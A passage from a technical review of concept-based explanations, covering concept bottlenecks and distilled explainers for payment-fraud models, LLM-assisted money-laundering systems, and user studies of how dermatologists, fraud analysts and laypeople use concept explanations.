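The baseline is so weak because it uses only 842 fraud labels, although the company had millions. A developer with few concept labels would normally train the decision on every payment and compute the concept loss only on payments that have concept labels. Comparing that model with the pre-trained ones would show what the rule labels contribute. The published comparison mostly shows that a fraud model needs more than 842 examples, and Belém and colleagues call the gain in recall unsurprising.

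The small test set makes the gain in concept precision less certain than the gain in recall. After training, at most about 460 expert-labelled payments remained for validation and testing. If all were used for testing and 37% were fraudulent, recall would be measured on about 170 frauds, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The 63-point gain in recall is far larger than that. But a concept present in a tenth of those payments would have only 46 positive cases, so a 5-point gain in concept precision could easily be due to chance.

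The researchers also ran each training method with only two random seeds, which set a network's starting weights and the order of its training data. They picked the best models using results on the test payments, which makes those results look slightly better than they are. They ask for more seeds and tests with other proportions of expert labels before anyone ranks the methods.

### What the concepts cost in fraud detection

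Neither JOEL's experiment nor that of Belém and colleagues included an ordinary fraud model trained on all the payments. Bento and colleagues added this comparison in 2022, using about 5.5 million payments to an online retailer. They trained a neural network, a concept bottleneck and LightGBM, a common program for gradient-boosted decision trees. LightGBM builds many small trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it.

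| Model | Fraud recall at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|
| LightGBM | 68.31% |
| Ordinary neural network | 65.55% |
| Concept bottleneck | 60.59% |

The test set contained a million payments. If 2% of them were fraudulent, as in the whole dataset, the bottleneck would miss about 1,500 frauds that LightGBM would catch. The bottleneck trails the ordinary network by about 5 of the 7.7 points, and the other 2.8 come from using a network instead of trees. So even if the concepts had not reduced accuracy at all, this retailer would have caught fewer frauds with the bottleneck than with LightGBM.

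A developer can't simply add a concept layer to LightGBM either, because the joint training method uses gradients to adjust all the layers of a network, and decision trees have no such layers. Bento and colleagues therefore used distillation, training a second model to reproduce the scores of an existing one. Their system, ConceptDistil, predicts the concepts in a payment and then uses them to estimate the original model's fraud score. The original model still makes every decision, so its recall doesn't change.

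### Concept teachers

ConceptDistil also needed concept labels. Analysts labelled 2,643 payments, drawn at random from those the retailer's fraud system had been most uncertain about. According to their appendix, Bento and colleagues used 1,934 of these to train "concept teachers", 203 to choose settings and 506 for testing. The teachers are random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. They estimated the probability of each concept in about 460,000 payments the fraud system had been uncertain about, and ConceptDistil trained on those probabilities.

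Labelling by rules sets "suspicious delivery" to zero if no delivery rule fires, whereas a teacher uses that as one piece of evidence among many and might return 0.3.

On the test payments, the teachers had a mean AUC of 0.757, and a network that learned only from their labels reached 0.781. Bento and colleagues attribute the improvement entirely to the larger amount of data, but the type of model also changed, from random forests to a neural network. For a concept present in 18% of 506 payments, the standard error of one AUC is about 0.03. Averaging over six concepts reduces the error, but the improvement of 0.024 is still small.

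The teachers' inputs create a risk that the AUC doesn't show. Besides the payment data, the teachers received the rules each payment had triggered and the decisions people had made about it. If analysts mark "suspicious delivery" more often on payments they reject, a teacher can learn to raise the probability of that concept whenever someone rejected the payment. A network trained on the teacher's labels would then learn a concept that is partly a fraud verdict, so the leakage would be present before the network was trained on any fraud labels.

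Bento and colleagues also write that the teachers reduced the labelling work by more than three orders of magnitude. But labelling about 500,000 payments by hand would have taken about 190 times as many labels as the analysts provided, which is only a little over two orders of magnitude.

The list of concepts had meanwhile shrunk to six. The table shows how often the analysts found each one.

| Concept | Legitimate payments | Fraudulent payments |
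|---|---|---|
| Good customer history | 27.9% | 14.3% |
| High speed ordering | 8.5% | 19.8% |
| Suspicious delivery | 20.2% | 31.0% |
| Suspicious device | 8.8% | 20.6% |
| Suspicious email | 18.9% | 30.2% |
| Suspicious items | 17.2% | 22.2% |

These figures describe difficult payments, so the concepts would probably separate fraud from legitimate payments better in the full data. But the taxonomy seems to have poor coverage where analysts need explanations. For example, flagging every payment with a suspicious device would catch 21% of the fraud in this sample and wrongly flag 9% of the legitimate payments. "Suspicious items" is almost as common in legitimate payments as in fraud. "Suspicious payment" and "suspicious IP", which JOEL had used, are no longer on the list, and Bento and colleagues don't explain why.

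### Rebuilding the score from concepts

ConceptDistil computes its copy of the fraud score as a weighted sum of the concept probabilities:

ŷ = Σ<sub>i</sub> α<sub>i</sub> ĉ<sub>i</sub>

A separate part of the network computes the weights α<sub>i</sub> from the payment's features, so the weights differ between payments. The analyst sees the product α<sub>i</sub>ĉ<sub>i</sub> as each concept's contribution.

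Bento and colleagues trained three variants. In the default variant, the model learns the copied score and the concepts together, so errors in the score can change the concept predictions. They call the resulting damage to the concepts "task contamination". It arises in the same way as leakage in a jointly trained bottleneck. The "no gradient" variant also trains both parts together but stops errors in the score from changing the concepts. The two-stage variant finishes training the concepts before it learns the weights.

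The table gives each variant's fidelity and its mean AUC for the concepts. Fidelity is 1 minus the average absolute difference between the original score and the copy. The researchers also trained one network only to copy the score and another only to predict the concepts.

| Model | Fidelity to LightGBM | Fidelity to neural network | Concept AUC with LightGBM | Concept AUC with neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
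| Score only | 93.31% | 98.44% | – | – |
| Concepts only | – | – | 78.12% | 78.12% |
| Default | 91.43% | 97.10% | 76.43% | 77.16% |
| No gradient | 87.20% | 95.26% | 76.28% | 77.58% |
| Two-stage | 88.07% | 94.73% | 78.12% | 78.12% |

Every variant copied the neural network more closely than it copied LightGBM, probably because the copy is a neural network too. This is a drawback because LightGBM caught more fraud and would be the better model to deploy. The default variant had the highest fidelity to both original models but lost 1 to 2 points of concept AUC.

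A fidelity of 91.43% means that the copy's score differs from the original's by 0.086 on average, not that the two models make the same decision on 91% of payments. Even a useless copy can have high fidelity. If the original gave a score of 0.05 to 90% of payments and 0.85 to the rest, a copy that always returned 0.05 would have a fidelity of 92%. Bento and colleagues don't compare their copies with a constant score or report how often the copy's and original's scores fall on the same side of the decision threshold.

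### Concepts that speak against fraud

The weights come from a softmax, which makes them all positive and makes them add up to 1, so the copied score is a weighted average of the concept probabilities. With the weights fixed, a higher probability for any concept, including "good customer history", raises the score.

Suppose a payment has a probability of 0.9 for "good customer history" and 0.1 for each of the five suspicious concepts. If the original model gives it a fraud score near 0.1, the copy can match that score only by giving the customer's history almost no weight. The analyst then sees an accepted payment for which the customer's good history, the strongest reason to accept it, contributes almost nothing to the score.

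The result is worse if someone has taken over a loyal customer's account and the original model scores the payment at 0.7. The customer's good history is the only concept with a probability above 0.1, so the weighted sum can reach 0.7 only if that concept gets most of the weight. Solving 0.9α + 0.1(1 − α) = 0.7 gives it a weight of 0.75 and a contribution of 0.675. The analyst would read that the payment looks fraudulent mainly because the customer has a good history.

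In the default variant, training can avoid this by raising one of the suspicious concepts, even if that concept is absent. The two-stage variant can't change its concepts, which may be one reason its fidelity is lower. A developer could fix the problem by allowing negative weights, or by replacing the concept with its opposite, such as "no established history".

Even when all the concepts support the same decision, different explanations can produce the same score. If "suspicious email" and "suspicious device" both have a probability of 0.9 and the other concepts 0.1, the copy can reach a score of 0.5 by giving a weight of 0.5 to either one. Fidelity would be perfect in both cases, but only one explanation could match what the original model used.

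The weights also let information bypass the concepts, because the network computes them from all the features. Two payments with identical concept probabilities can get different scores, which couldn't happen with a strict bottleneck. High fidelity therefore doesn't show that the six concepts account for the original model's decisions.

### A causal graph over the concepts

In *DiConStruct* (2024), Moreira, Bono and colleagues replaced the weighted average with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects and eventually lead to the fraud score. In an example from the fraud data, "suspicious device" has a strong arrow to the score, and the absence of "good customer history" raises the probability of several suspicious concepts.

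A network first computes a base value *u*<sub>k</sub> for each concept from the payment's features. The explainer then works through the graph from causes to effects. In the simpler version, which uses the same weights for every payment, it calculates

logit(ĉ<sub>k</sub>) = *b*<sub>k</sub> + logit(*u*<sub>k</sub>) + Σ<sub>j</sub> *w*<sub>jk</sub> logit(ĉ<sub>j</sub>)

The sum runs over the concepts with an arrow to concept *k*, and logit(*p*) is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The copied fraud score has the same formula without a base value. The weights can be negative, so a good customer history can count against fraud.

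Suppose "good customer history" has a probability of 0.1, which is a logit of −2.20. Its arrow to "suspicious device" has a weight of −0.5, so it adds 1.10 to the device's logit. If the device's other terms are zero, its probability is 0.75. The fraud score has a bias of −1, a weight of 1 on the device's logit and a weight of −0.5 on the history's logit. The fraud score's logit is −1 + 1.10 + 1.10 = 1.20, so the copied score is 0.77.

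The explainer measures how much a concept matters by switching it on and off. Moreira and colleagues set "on" to the 95th percentile of the concept's training scores and "off" to the 5th. If these are 0.95 and 0.05, switching the device concept off lowers the score from 0.77 to 0.05, and switching it on raises the score from 0.77 to 0.95. The concept's attribution is the sum of the two absolute changes, here about 0.90.

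They call each change the "total concept effect", but they describe calculating it with all other concept predictions held fixed. In the example, switching on the good history then lowers the score to 0.20. If the device probability could also change according to the graph, the score would fall to 0.02. The published procedure therefore seems to omit the indirect effects that the graph was meant to represent.

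The graph can come from experts or from algorithms that infer arrows from correlations. Moreira and colleagues tried three such algorithms and a trivial graph in which every concept points only to the score. When they copied the fraud network with fixed weights, fidelity was between 96.1% and 96.6% for all four graphs. An analyst could therefore see quite different causal explanations for the same payment, and fidelity would not help them choose between them.

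### What a fidelity of 99% shows

The table shows the main results for the fraud network. The copies don't make decisions, so recall is that of the original model.

| Model | Fraud recall | Fidelity | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 63.35% | – | – |
| Jointly trained bottleneck | 47.47% | – | 82.34% |
| Copy without concepts | 63.35% | 97.86% | – |
| Bottleneck trained as a copy | 63.35% | 96.19% | 82.57% |
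| DiConStruct, same weights for every payment | 63.35% | 96.62% | 82.58% |
| DiConStruct, separate weights for each payment | 63.35% | 99.27% | 82.45% |

The 16-point gap between the joint bottleneck and the original network probably overstates how much performance is lost by using concepts. Moreira and colleagues trained their explainers and baselines on the 460,000 uncertain payments, whereas the original models had probably been trained on all 4.8 million. Bento and colleagues earlier found a 5-point gap between a bottleneck and an ordinary network, which is a better estimate for this retailer.

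The concept accuracies make the explainers look better than they are. The six concepts are absent from 81.7% of the analysts' labels on average, so a model that marked every concept as absent would be about 82% accurate. At the cutoff of 0.5 that Moreira and colleagues used, the explainers are hardly more accurate than that. They do rank payments by concept better than chance, as the AUCs of the similar ConceptDistil models show.

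The version of DiConStruct that computes separate weights for each payment has the highest fidelity. The network that computes these weights receives the original model's fraud score as an input, and Moreira and colleagues attribute the high fidelity to this.

A short calculation shows how little the concepts need to contribute. In this version, a concept *j* adds logit(ĉ<sub>j</sub>) × *W* to the logit of the copied score, where *W* can depend on the original score *y*<sub>B</sub>. If the network learns

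*W* = logit(*y*<sub>B</sub>) / logit(ĉ<sub>j</sub>)

then the concept's contribution is exactly logit(*y*<sub>B</sub>), and the copy is perfect. This works for any concept whose probability isn't exactly 0.5, even a meaningless one. For an original score of 0.9 and a "suspicious email" probability of 0.2, the weight would be about −1.6, and the explanation would say that a harmless-looking email address made the payment look fraudulent.

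The results don't show that the trained explainers do exactly this, but the explainers did copy the original model more closely than a network that could use all the features and had no concepts. The gap is larger for LightGBM, where the explainer's fidelity was more than 99% and the network's was 90.75%. The explainer is very unlikely to have done this through the concepts, so its fidelity mostly shows that the original score reached the output.

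The effect of switching on a concept also varied much more between payments in this version, with a variance of about 0.33, compared with 0.06 when all payments shared the same weights. Moreira and colleagues take this as a sign that the explanations fit individual payments better, but arbitrary weights would also increase the variance. A developer could distinguish the two by running the explainer on one payment with the fraud score of another. If the output follows the borrowed score, the concepts aren't determining it.

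### Joint training or distillation

With joint training, correcting a concept can change the decision. However, Bento and colleagues measured a 5-point loss in recall, and the firm also loses any advantages of the decision trees it gives up. The concept scores may also carry information beyond the concepts they are named for, which is called leakage.

Distillation doesn't reduce recall, and the firm can add it to any model. However, the explanation describes the copy rather than the original model. If an analyst corrects "suspicious delivery", the copy's score changes but the original model's decision doesn't. The two models can also give nearly the same scores for different reasons. LightGBM might base its score on the number of cards tried, while the copy reproduces that score from a suspicious device that often occurs in the same payments.

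These worries still apply to newer methods such as *AnyBottle* (2026), which trains a concept bottleneck to match an existing model's behaviour on images and texts and uses an automated agent to name the concepts. According to its impact statement, the bottleneck matches the original model without testing whether that model is correct, and people should review the concept names before anyone uses them for consequential decisions.

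The choice depends on what the explanation is for. If analysts must be able to change the decision by correcting a concept, they need a model that decides through its concepts. If they mainly need to know where to look in an order, a copy is probably enough, and a separately predicted list of concepts might work just as well. A retailer that loses money on every missed fraud will usually prefer to keep its best model.

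Neither method adds a concept that the taxonomy lacks. When a fraudster has persuaded a customer to place an order herself, a strict bottleneck can catch the fraud only through leakage. With distillation, the original model may catch it, but the copy has to express the score through its six concepts. Moreira and colleagues list completeness as a necessary condition for valid explanations and call it a strong assumption. They add that algorithms for finding the causal graph can't make up for missing concepts.

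Distillation has an advantage here because, if the copy can use only the concepts, with no side path, its errors show where the concepts fall short. When the original score is 0.9 and the copy returns 0.3, the system could warn the analyst that the listed concepts don't explain the score. Experts could then look through such payments for a shared property. Moreira and colleagues recommend a similar check when experts draw up the graph, since low fidelity and poor concept predictions together may mean the list is very incomplete. This check wouldn't work with the version that receives the original score, because its fidelity is high regardless of the concepts.

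It also fails when the original model doesn't detect the fraud. *FRAUDGUESS* reports a pattern called "Double Machine-gun", in which cards make many synchronised transactions of the same amount. Its users first considered these transactions legitimate and confirmed them as fraud only after the system raised an alarm. A model trained on the earlier labels would have learned to accept them, and its copy would have accepted them too, so nobody would have noticed that a concept was missing.

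### Fraud and credit systems since 2025

Recent systems in finance avoid the shortage of concept labels in other ways. Some explain an existing model through its features and use a language model to put the result into words. Others calculate warning signs with ordinary code.

*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the bank OCBC uses to find money mules, people whose accounts pass on the proceeds of fraud. LightGBM scores each customer using 280 features. A language model then turns the ten features with the largest SHAP values into a short list of "red flags" with reasons. Its instructions require it to name the features behind each red flag and not to speculate beyond them.

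Analysts confirmed 89% of this system's alerts, compared with 61% under the old rules, and alerts rose from 211 to 302 a month. Confirmed mules therefore rose from about 129 to about 269 a month. The bank replaced the detection method and the explanations at the same time, so these figures are weak evidence of the explanations' effect. Analysts also read the red flags before they decide whether an alert is correct, which could make them more likely to confirm it.

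The red flags resemble concepts, but their names don't come from a fixed expert list. A language model can therefore describe a pattern that isn't in any taxonomy, as long as the features capture it. But the bank can't calculate an AUC for "suspicious delivery" if the system has no fixed output for it. *Co-Investigator AI* (2025), which helps banks to write reports on suspected money laundering, stays closer to a taxonomy. It flags broad categories such as "atypical payment behavior" and estimates the probability of known types of crime, including romance scams and identity theft.

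Credit scoring also still relies on features. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) studies how a bank can explain a declined application when boosted trees produced the score. The reasons are characteristics of the credit record, such as recent payment problems or heavy use of available credit. The leading reason can change with the group of applicants used for comparison. DiConStruct's attributions similarly depend on the choice of which values count as "on" and "off".

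*JevRisk* (Yang, Huang et al., 2026) rates bank customers for money-laundering risk without any labelled cases. Ordinary code first checks eight red flags based on indicators from Canada's financial intelligence agency, such as a cash deposit of at least $10,000. Where the agency gives no amount, the threshold is the 95th percentile among the bank's customers. Jev, the language model that answers fixed questions, then receives the red flags, the customer's profile and a summary of the account's activity. It estimates the probability that the customer's occupation is high-risk and the probability that the customer is high-risk. The risk score is the product of the two.

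On synthetic bank data, this score had an AUC of 0.923, compared with 0.830 for counting the red flags and 0.898 for a method that detects unusual activity. Yang and colleagues report that the score did at least as well as models trained on about a thousand labelled customers. Belém and colleagues had roughly the same number of expert labels, but those labels were for concepts, and their company already had millions of fraud labels.

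Code computes the red flags, so they're correct by definition and need no training examples, but they don't determine the score. In one example, a teacher received a small transfer from abroad, and an unemployed customer sent out five times more money than came in. Both have the same red flag, but Jev gives the unemployed customer a higher score because the profile and account activity also affect the score directly. A developer could test how complete the eight red flags are by training a classifier on them alone. Unlike a simple count, a classifier can give some flags more weight than others.

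## Studies with experts who label concepts and who use concept explanations

Balayan and colleagues had to draw up a fraud taxonomy with their analysts, but many doctors already had lists of concepts for describing findings and checking diagnoses. Even with such a list, doctors often choose different concepts for the same image. Doctors tend to trust a model more when they see its concepts, but their decisions improve only slightly, if at all.

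### Concept lists in medicine

Dermatologists use the seven-point checklist to decide whether a mole might be a melanoma. The doctor looks for seven features, adds up the points for those she finds, and usually suspects melanoma if the total is three or more. Each feature is worth at most two points, so she needs to find at least two. Radiologists have a similar vocabulary for breast images, BI-RADS, which the American College of Radiology created to standardise their reports.

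In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) built a taxonomy by combining features from several published lists, including the seven-point checklist, and revised it after dermatologists had tried it. It has ten criteria for melanoma, such as "grey patterns", and eight for a nevus, an ordinary mole. Some apply only to certain parts of the body, such as the face. A panel of dermatologists approved the taxonomy.

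Some dermatologists describe a mole with metaphors and others with plain geometric terms. Chanda and colleagues warn that choosing one vocabulary could put off doctors who use the other.

Two dermatologists chose the 48 concepts for SkinCon, a public dataset that researchers use to train concept models. The concepts are standard descriptive terms, such as "plaque" and "scale". In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) kept only the 22 concepts that occur at least 50 times in about 3,900 images, so their model's explanations can't include the other 26.

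### How often clinicians choose the same concepts

In the first phase of the melanoma study, clinicians diagnosed images without help and selected the criteria that supported each diagnosis. Chanda and colleagues then used the Dice coefficient to compare the selections of clinicians who had seen the same image. For two clinicians, the coefficient is twice the number of criteria they both selected, divided by the total number of selections they made. If each selects three criteria and they have one in common, the coefficient is 2/6, or 0.33.

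Agreement averaged 0.28 across 5,165 pairs of clinicians and 0.27 between clinicians and the model. These figures show only that the model agrees with clinicians about as little as clinicians agree with each other, although Chanda and colleagues call this strong alignment.

Part of the disagreement is about the diagnosis, since a clinician who sees a melanoma will select from a different half of the list than one who sees a nevus. The average overlap between clinician and model was 0.46 when both diagnosed melanoma and 0.23 when both diagnosed a nevus. Since the overall average was 0.27, the overlap must have been close to zero when they disagreed on the diagnosis.

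The same probably holds between clinicians. On average, they got 66% of diagnoses right in this phase. If their mistakes were independent, two clinicians would give different diagnoses about 45% of the time. If the overlap were zero in those cases, it would have to be about 0.5 when they agreed. But clinicians tend to make mistakes on the same difficult images, so they probably agreed more often than this, and the overlap when they agreed was probably below 0.5.

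The training labels came from 14 other dermatologists, who labelled 3,611 images. One of them labelled every image, and at least one colleague also labelled each mole. The researchers counted a criterion as present if any annotator had selected it. This keeps features that some annotators overlooked, but it also means that one annotator's habits can affect the labels.

One annotator selected "melanoma simulator", a criterion for a nevus that looks like a melanoma, for most of the nevus images. It became the model's most common explanation for a nevus, but many of the clinicians in the study did not agree with it. Requiring two annotators to agree would have removed many of these labels, along with some correct ones.

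The annotators also knew the true diagnosis, because Chanda and colleagues did not want misdiagnoses to spoil the labels. But a dermatologist who knows that a mole is a melanoma will look for melanoma criteria and may find a "grey pattern" she would otherwise have ignored. The concept labels may therefore contain information about the diagnosis that a doctor could not get from the image alone.

### Annotators who are unsure

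A yes-or-no label doesn't show whether the annotator was sure. In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Barker and colleagues (2023) asked 89 crowdworkers to give probabilities instead. Each person labelled 28 groups of attributes, such as wing colour, in each of two bird photographs, which produced 4,984 answers in total. For each group, they picked the plausible options and dragged a bar to show how likely each one was.

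The researchers compared these probabilities with the usual attributes of each species. Most annotators were reasonably well calibrated, but they tended to underestimate the probability of unlikely options and overestimate that of likely ones. Average calibration also looked better because annotators often correctly gave rare colours such as purple a probability of zero. The annotators were not experts, and half of the photographs were ones that concept models had misclassified, so the results don't show how well a dermatologist would estimate her own uncertainty.

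The original bird dataset records uncertainty more simply, as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". To use these answers, a developer has to decide what probability "probably" stands for, and Collins and colleagues found that this choice could change a model's accuracy considerably. The developer must also guess which options the annotator was unsure about. For example, an annotator who answers "probably" for a dagger-shaped beak may be certain that the beak isn't rounded.

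Models trained only on zeros and ones can handle an uncertain correction badly. Suppose a model gives a payment a fraud probability of 0.99 if the delivery is suspicious and 0.01 if it isn't. If an analyst is 70% sure the delivery is suspicious, the fraud probability should be 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 0.70. But if she enters 0.7 into a logistic regression that gives those two outputs, it returns 0.86, because it treats her uncertainty as a lower degree of suspiciousness.

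A developer could avoid this by running the model with the concept present and again with it absent, then averaging the two outputs, weighted by her probability that the concept is present. One uncertain concept requires only two runs, but ten would require 1,024, one for each combination.

Collins and colleagues instead trained models on uncertain labels, which made the models better at using uncertain corrections as long as the labels were not too uncertain. But the models still had trouble with the crowdworkers' real probabilities. Some corrections turned a wrong answer into a right one, but others did the reverse.

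### How long the list should be

A longer list of concepts can describe more of what determines the decision, but each concept has fewer examples. Finer concepts also give annotators more ways to disagree. Two dermatologists might agree that a mole's edge is irregular, but one might select "black dots" and the other "radial lines".

Long lists of concepts are also harder to use. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, showed images to 125 people online and asked them which concepts were present. A fourth group in the table saw example images instead of concepts. Everyone also guessed which of four categories the model had chosen.

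| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per image | Correct guesses of the model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

With 32 concepts, people took almost three times as long as with 8, missed more of the concepts that were present, and predicted the model's output no better. The researchers told people that longer explanations match the model more often, then asked how many concepts they would like. Of those asked, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64.

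Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32 concepts in an explanation. This limit needn't apply to the taxonomy, because a model can score 48 concepts and display only the few that contributed most to its decision. A shorter list is easier to read, but a doctor who wants to know whether the model missed something would need to check every concept, as the people in this experiment had to. Hiding most of the concepts therefore makes the explanation harder to correct.

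The researchers also found that many concepts are harder for a model to learn than the decisions they are supposed to explain. They measured this with average precision, adjusted for how common each attribute or species is. In the bird dataset, the median was 2.3% for attributes and 65.9% for species. The comparison favours the species, because the attribute detectors were only linear classifiers on top of an existing network. Still, the low figure is a reason for caution about the roughly 97% accuracy that Koh and colleagues reported for bird attributes. Most attributes are absent from most birds, so a model can often be right just by predicting that an attribute is absent.

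### Dermatologists with and without explanations

To measure whether an explanation is useful, researchers need to compare people who see only the model's verdict with people who see both the verdict and the explanation. If they instead compare people who have the complete system with people who have no help, they can't separate the benefit of the explanation from that of the verdict.

Chanda and colleagues made both comparisons with 116 clinicians. Their model detects the criteria on the list and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two. It was 81% accurate, about the same as an ordinary network at 80%. The clinicians first worked alone, then saw the model's diagnosis, and finally also saw the criteria it had detected and where they were in the image. The accuracy figures are balanced, meaning that they average the share of melanomas and the share of nevi diagnosed correctly.

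| | No model | Diagnosis | Diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the model | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the model was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The model's diagnosis alone raised the clinicians' accuracy by about six points. Adding the explanation raised accuracy by less than one more point, which was not statistically significant. But it raised the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12% and their trust in the model's diagnoses by 18%.

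The extra trust was not well targeted. In the last phase, the model also displayed how certain it was, but clinicians trusted its uncertain diagnoses as much as its confident ones, with average ratings of 6.96 and 6.95 out of 10. They also agreed somewhat more often with its mistakes. That increase could be due to chance (95% interval from −1.2 to 10.9 points), but an explanation that helped clinicians spot mistakes should have made them agree with mistakes less often.

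Every clinician in the study saw the explanations last, so practice may have contributed to the changes. The last phase added criteria, marked regions and the model's certainty together, so the results don't show how much the concepts contributed.

Clinicians who regularly took part in scientific discussions about examining moles gained more from the explanations than others did. Those who rarely examined moles with a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for skin, were most accurate when they saw the model's diagnosis without the explanation. The explanations list technical criteria, which may distract clinicians who can't check them.

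In 2025, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* did report a statistically significant gain. 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images while a device tracked their eyes. Their balanced accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher with explanations than with an ordinary model, a gain of less than half an image per dermatologist. The two results don't contradict each other, because a real gain of one to three points could easily be too small for the first study to detect. The dermatologists also looked at more places in the image when they disagreed with the model, so disagreement seems to prompt a closer look.

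### People who can correct the concepts

In a study by Furby and colleagues, 12 doctors with experience in dermatology each diagnosed ten images and could change the model's concepts. The model was right on 70% of the images. Seven of the doctors made 93 changes in total, but only 14 changed the model's prediction.

About half of the changes were attempts to correct a mistake. With the rest, the doctors seemed to be exploring how the model worked, for example by moving a concept's score up and then back down. The changes usually made the concept scores more accurate but mostly did not improve the model's final predictions. Corrections had appeared more helpful in the simulations by Koh and colleagues because software entered the true value of each concept.

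The doctors were right 78.3% of the time. The study shows how experts use corrections, although 12 people are too few for precise figures. It can't show whether the model helped, because no doctor worked without the model or saw only its decision.

In a larger study by Furby and colleagues, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from a model. The concepts were facts about the cards, such as the total of the player's hand. With an accurate model, people who saw the concepts made the right move 91.0% of the time, compared with 84.6% for those who saw only the advice. With a less accurate model, the figures were 81.4% and 78.1%. The combined difference was statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that concepts can't do harm. Letting people correct the concepts did not significantly improve their play further.

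Bogani and colleagues had enough participants to compare these conditions more reliably. In the email study, people were right 83% of the time whether they could correct the concepts or only see them. In a second study, people had to tell two species of sparrow apart.

| Help from the model | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|
| None | 73% |
| Verdict | 79% |
| Verdict and concepts | 82% |
| Verdict and correctable concepts | 83% |

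Both groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people without help, while the group that saw only the verdict did not. But the three groups with help did not differ significantly from each other, so the study doesn't establish that seeing concepts helps people more than seeing only the verdict.

About a third of those who could correct concepts never did so. When they were excluded, accuracy on sparrows was 86%, and the improvement over the verdict alone was barely significant. However, excluding people because of what they did during the experiment undoes the random assignment, and those who corrected concepts may simply have tried harder. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion made no difference in the email study. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because effort may matter more with unfamiliar birds than with emails.

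People also corrected concepts more accurately with sparrows than with emails. They changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the correct ones for sparrows, compared with 22% and 9% for emails. A striped chest is easier to check than "time pressure" in an email. Fraud analysts are more like the email readers, since they know the task well and their concepts are open to interpretation. Corrections may therefore help them less than the sparrow results suggest.

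The people who corrected concepts were also less likely than those who saw only the model's prediction to say that the model could outperform a novice, probably because they had noticed its mistakes. This group was more accurate on sparrows but had a lower opinion of the model, whereas the dermatologists in the study by Chanda and colleagues trusted their model more without becoming significantly more accurate. Trust ratings are therefore a poor substitute for measuring how accurately people decide.

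### Explanations that are imprecise or wrong

Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, tested whether people can tell a harmless imprecision from a serious mistake. She showed 33 people railway scenes that a simulated model had classified as dangerous or safe. The model's explanation was a set of snippets from other images, meant to show what it had recognised in the scene.

For a person walking on the tracks, a precise explanation showed other people walking on tracks, and a more general one showed people doing various things on tracks. Other explanations consistently showed the same wrong action, showed people in the wrong position relative to the tracks, or matched only an irrelevant feature, such as clothing.

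People rated the general explanations lower than the precise ones and about the same as those with the wrong action. They were much more sensitive to mistakes about the tracks. Müller had expected people to value the general explanations, because these would suggest that the model had understood why the scene was dangerous.

Named concepts may avoid some of this problem, since users can see from the name "person on the tracks" what the snippets have in common. But the result suggests that users may mistake a broad concept for an error. The study measured people's ratings of the model, so it doesn't show whether a poor explanation would have led them to miss a dangerous scene.

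### Fraud analysts and feature attributions

Professional fraud analysts have taken part in two experiments with feature-attribution explanations. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, three analysts reviewed real payments using the payment data alone, the data and the model's score, or the data, the score and an explanation. The explanations came from LIME, SHAP or a similar method called TreeInterpreter.

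The analysts were most accurate, but also slowest, when they saw only the data. Adding the score made them faster but much less accurate, and the explanations recovered only some of the lost accuracy. Comparing only the score with and without explanations would have shown that explanations help, but not that the analysts were more accurate without the model.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with the same analysts under more realistic conditions. They lowered the share of fraudulent payments from half to 15%, the actual rate among payments that this retailer sends for review. Analysts could also pass a payment to a senior colleague, as they can at work.

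The second experiment measured money instead of accuracy. Its measure, percent dollar regret, is the revenue that wrong decisions cost the retailer, divided by the revenue from perfect decisions:

(Σ<sub>rejected legitimate</sub> (β + δλ)*v* + Σ<sub>accepted fraud</sub> α*v*) / Σ<sub>legitimate</sub> (1 + λ)*v*

Here *v* is the value of a payment, β is the chance of losing the sale after a wrong rejection, and δ is the chance of losing the customer. λ is the customer's expected future spending and α is the cost of accepting a fraud, both as multiples of *v*.

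Suppose λ = 1, β = 0.5, δ = 0.2 and α = 2, and the legitimate payments total $8,500. An analyst whose only mistake is rejecting a legitimate $20 order costs the retailer $14, a regret of 0.1%. An analyst whose only mistake is accepting a $1,000 fraud costs it $2,000, a regret of 11.8%. Both analysts have the same accuracy.

Amarasinghe and colleagues also showed some analysts random or irrelevant explanations as a placebo. If these help as much as the real ones, the benefit can't come from what the explanations contain.

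With these changes, the researchers found no evidence that the explanations improved the analysts' decisions. This doesn't prove that the explanations are useless, because each condition had 500 payments, of which about 75 would have been fraudulent, and a few large payments can dominate a measure based on money. But the favourable comparison in the first experiment clearly can't be taken as evidence that the explanations help analysts at work.

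Neither experiment tested concepts. Balayan, Bento, Moreira and their colleagues measured how well their fraud models predicted concepts or reproduced a score. Those measurements don't show whether analysts decide better when they see the concepts. The study by Bogani and colleagues comes closer to answering that question, but its participants were members of the public, and they worked with emails rather than payments.

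The design of Amarasinghe and colleagues would also suit a trial of concept explanations. Analysts could review payments with the score alone, with the score and the model's concepts, or with the score and randomly chosen concepts. The payments should include frauds that the taxonomy can't describe, such as an order from a deceived customer. The trial would then show whether analysts become more likely to accept such an order when the model explains it with "all details match".
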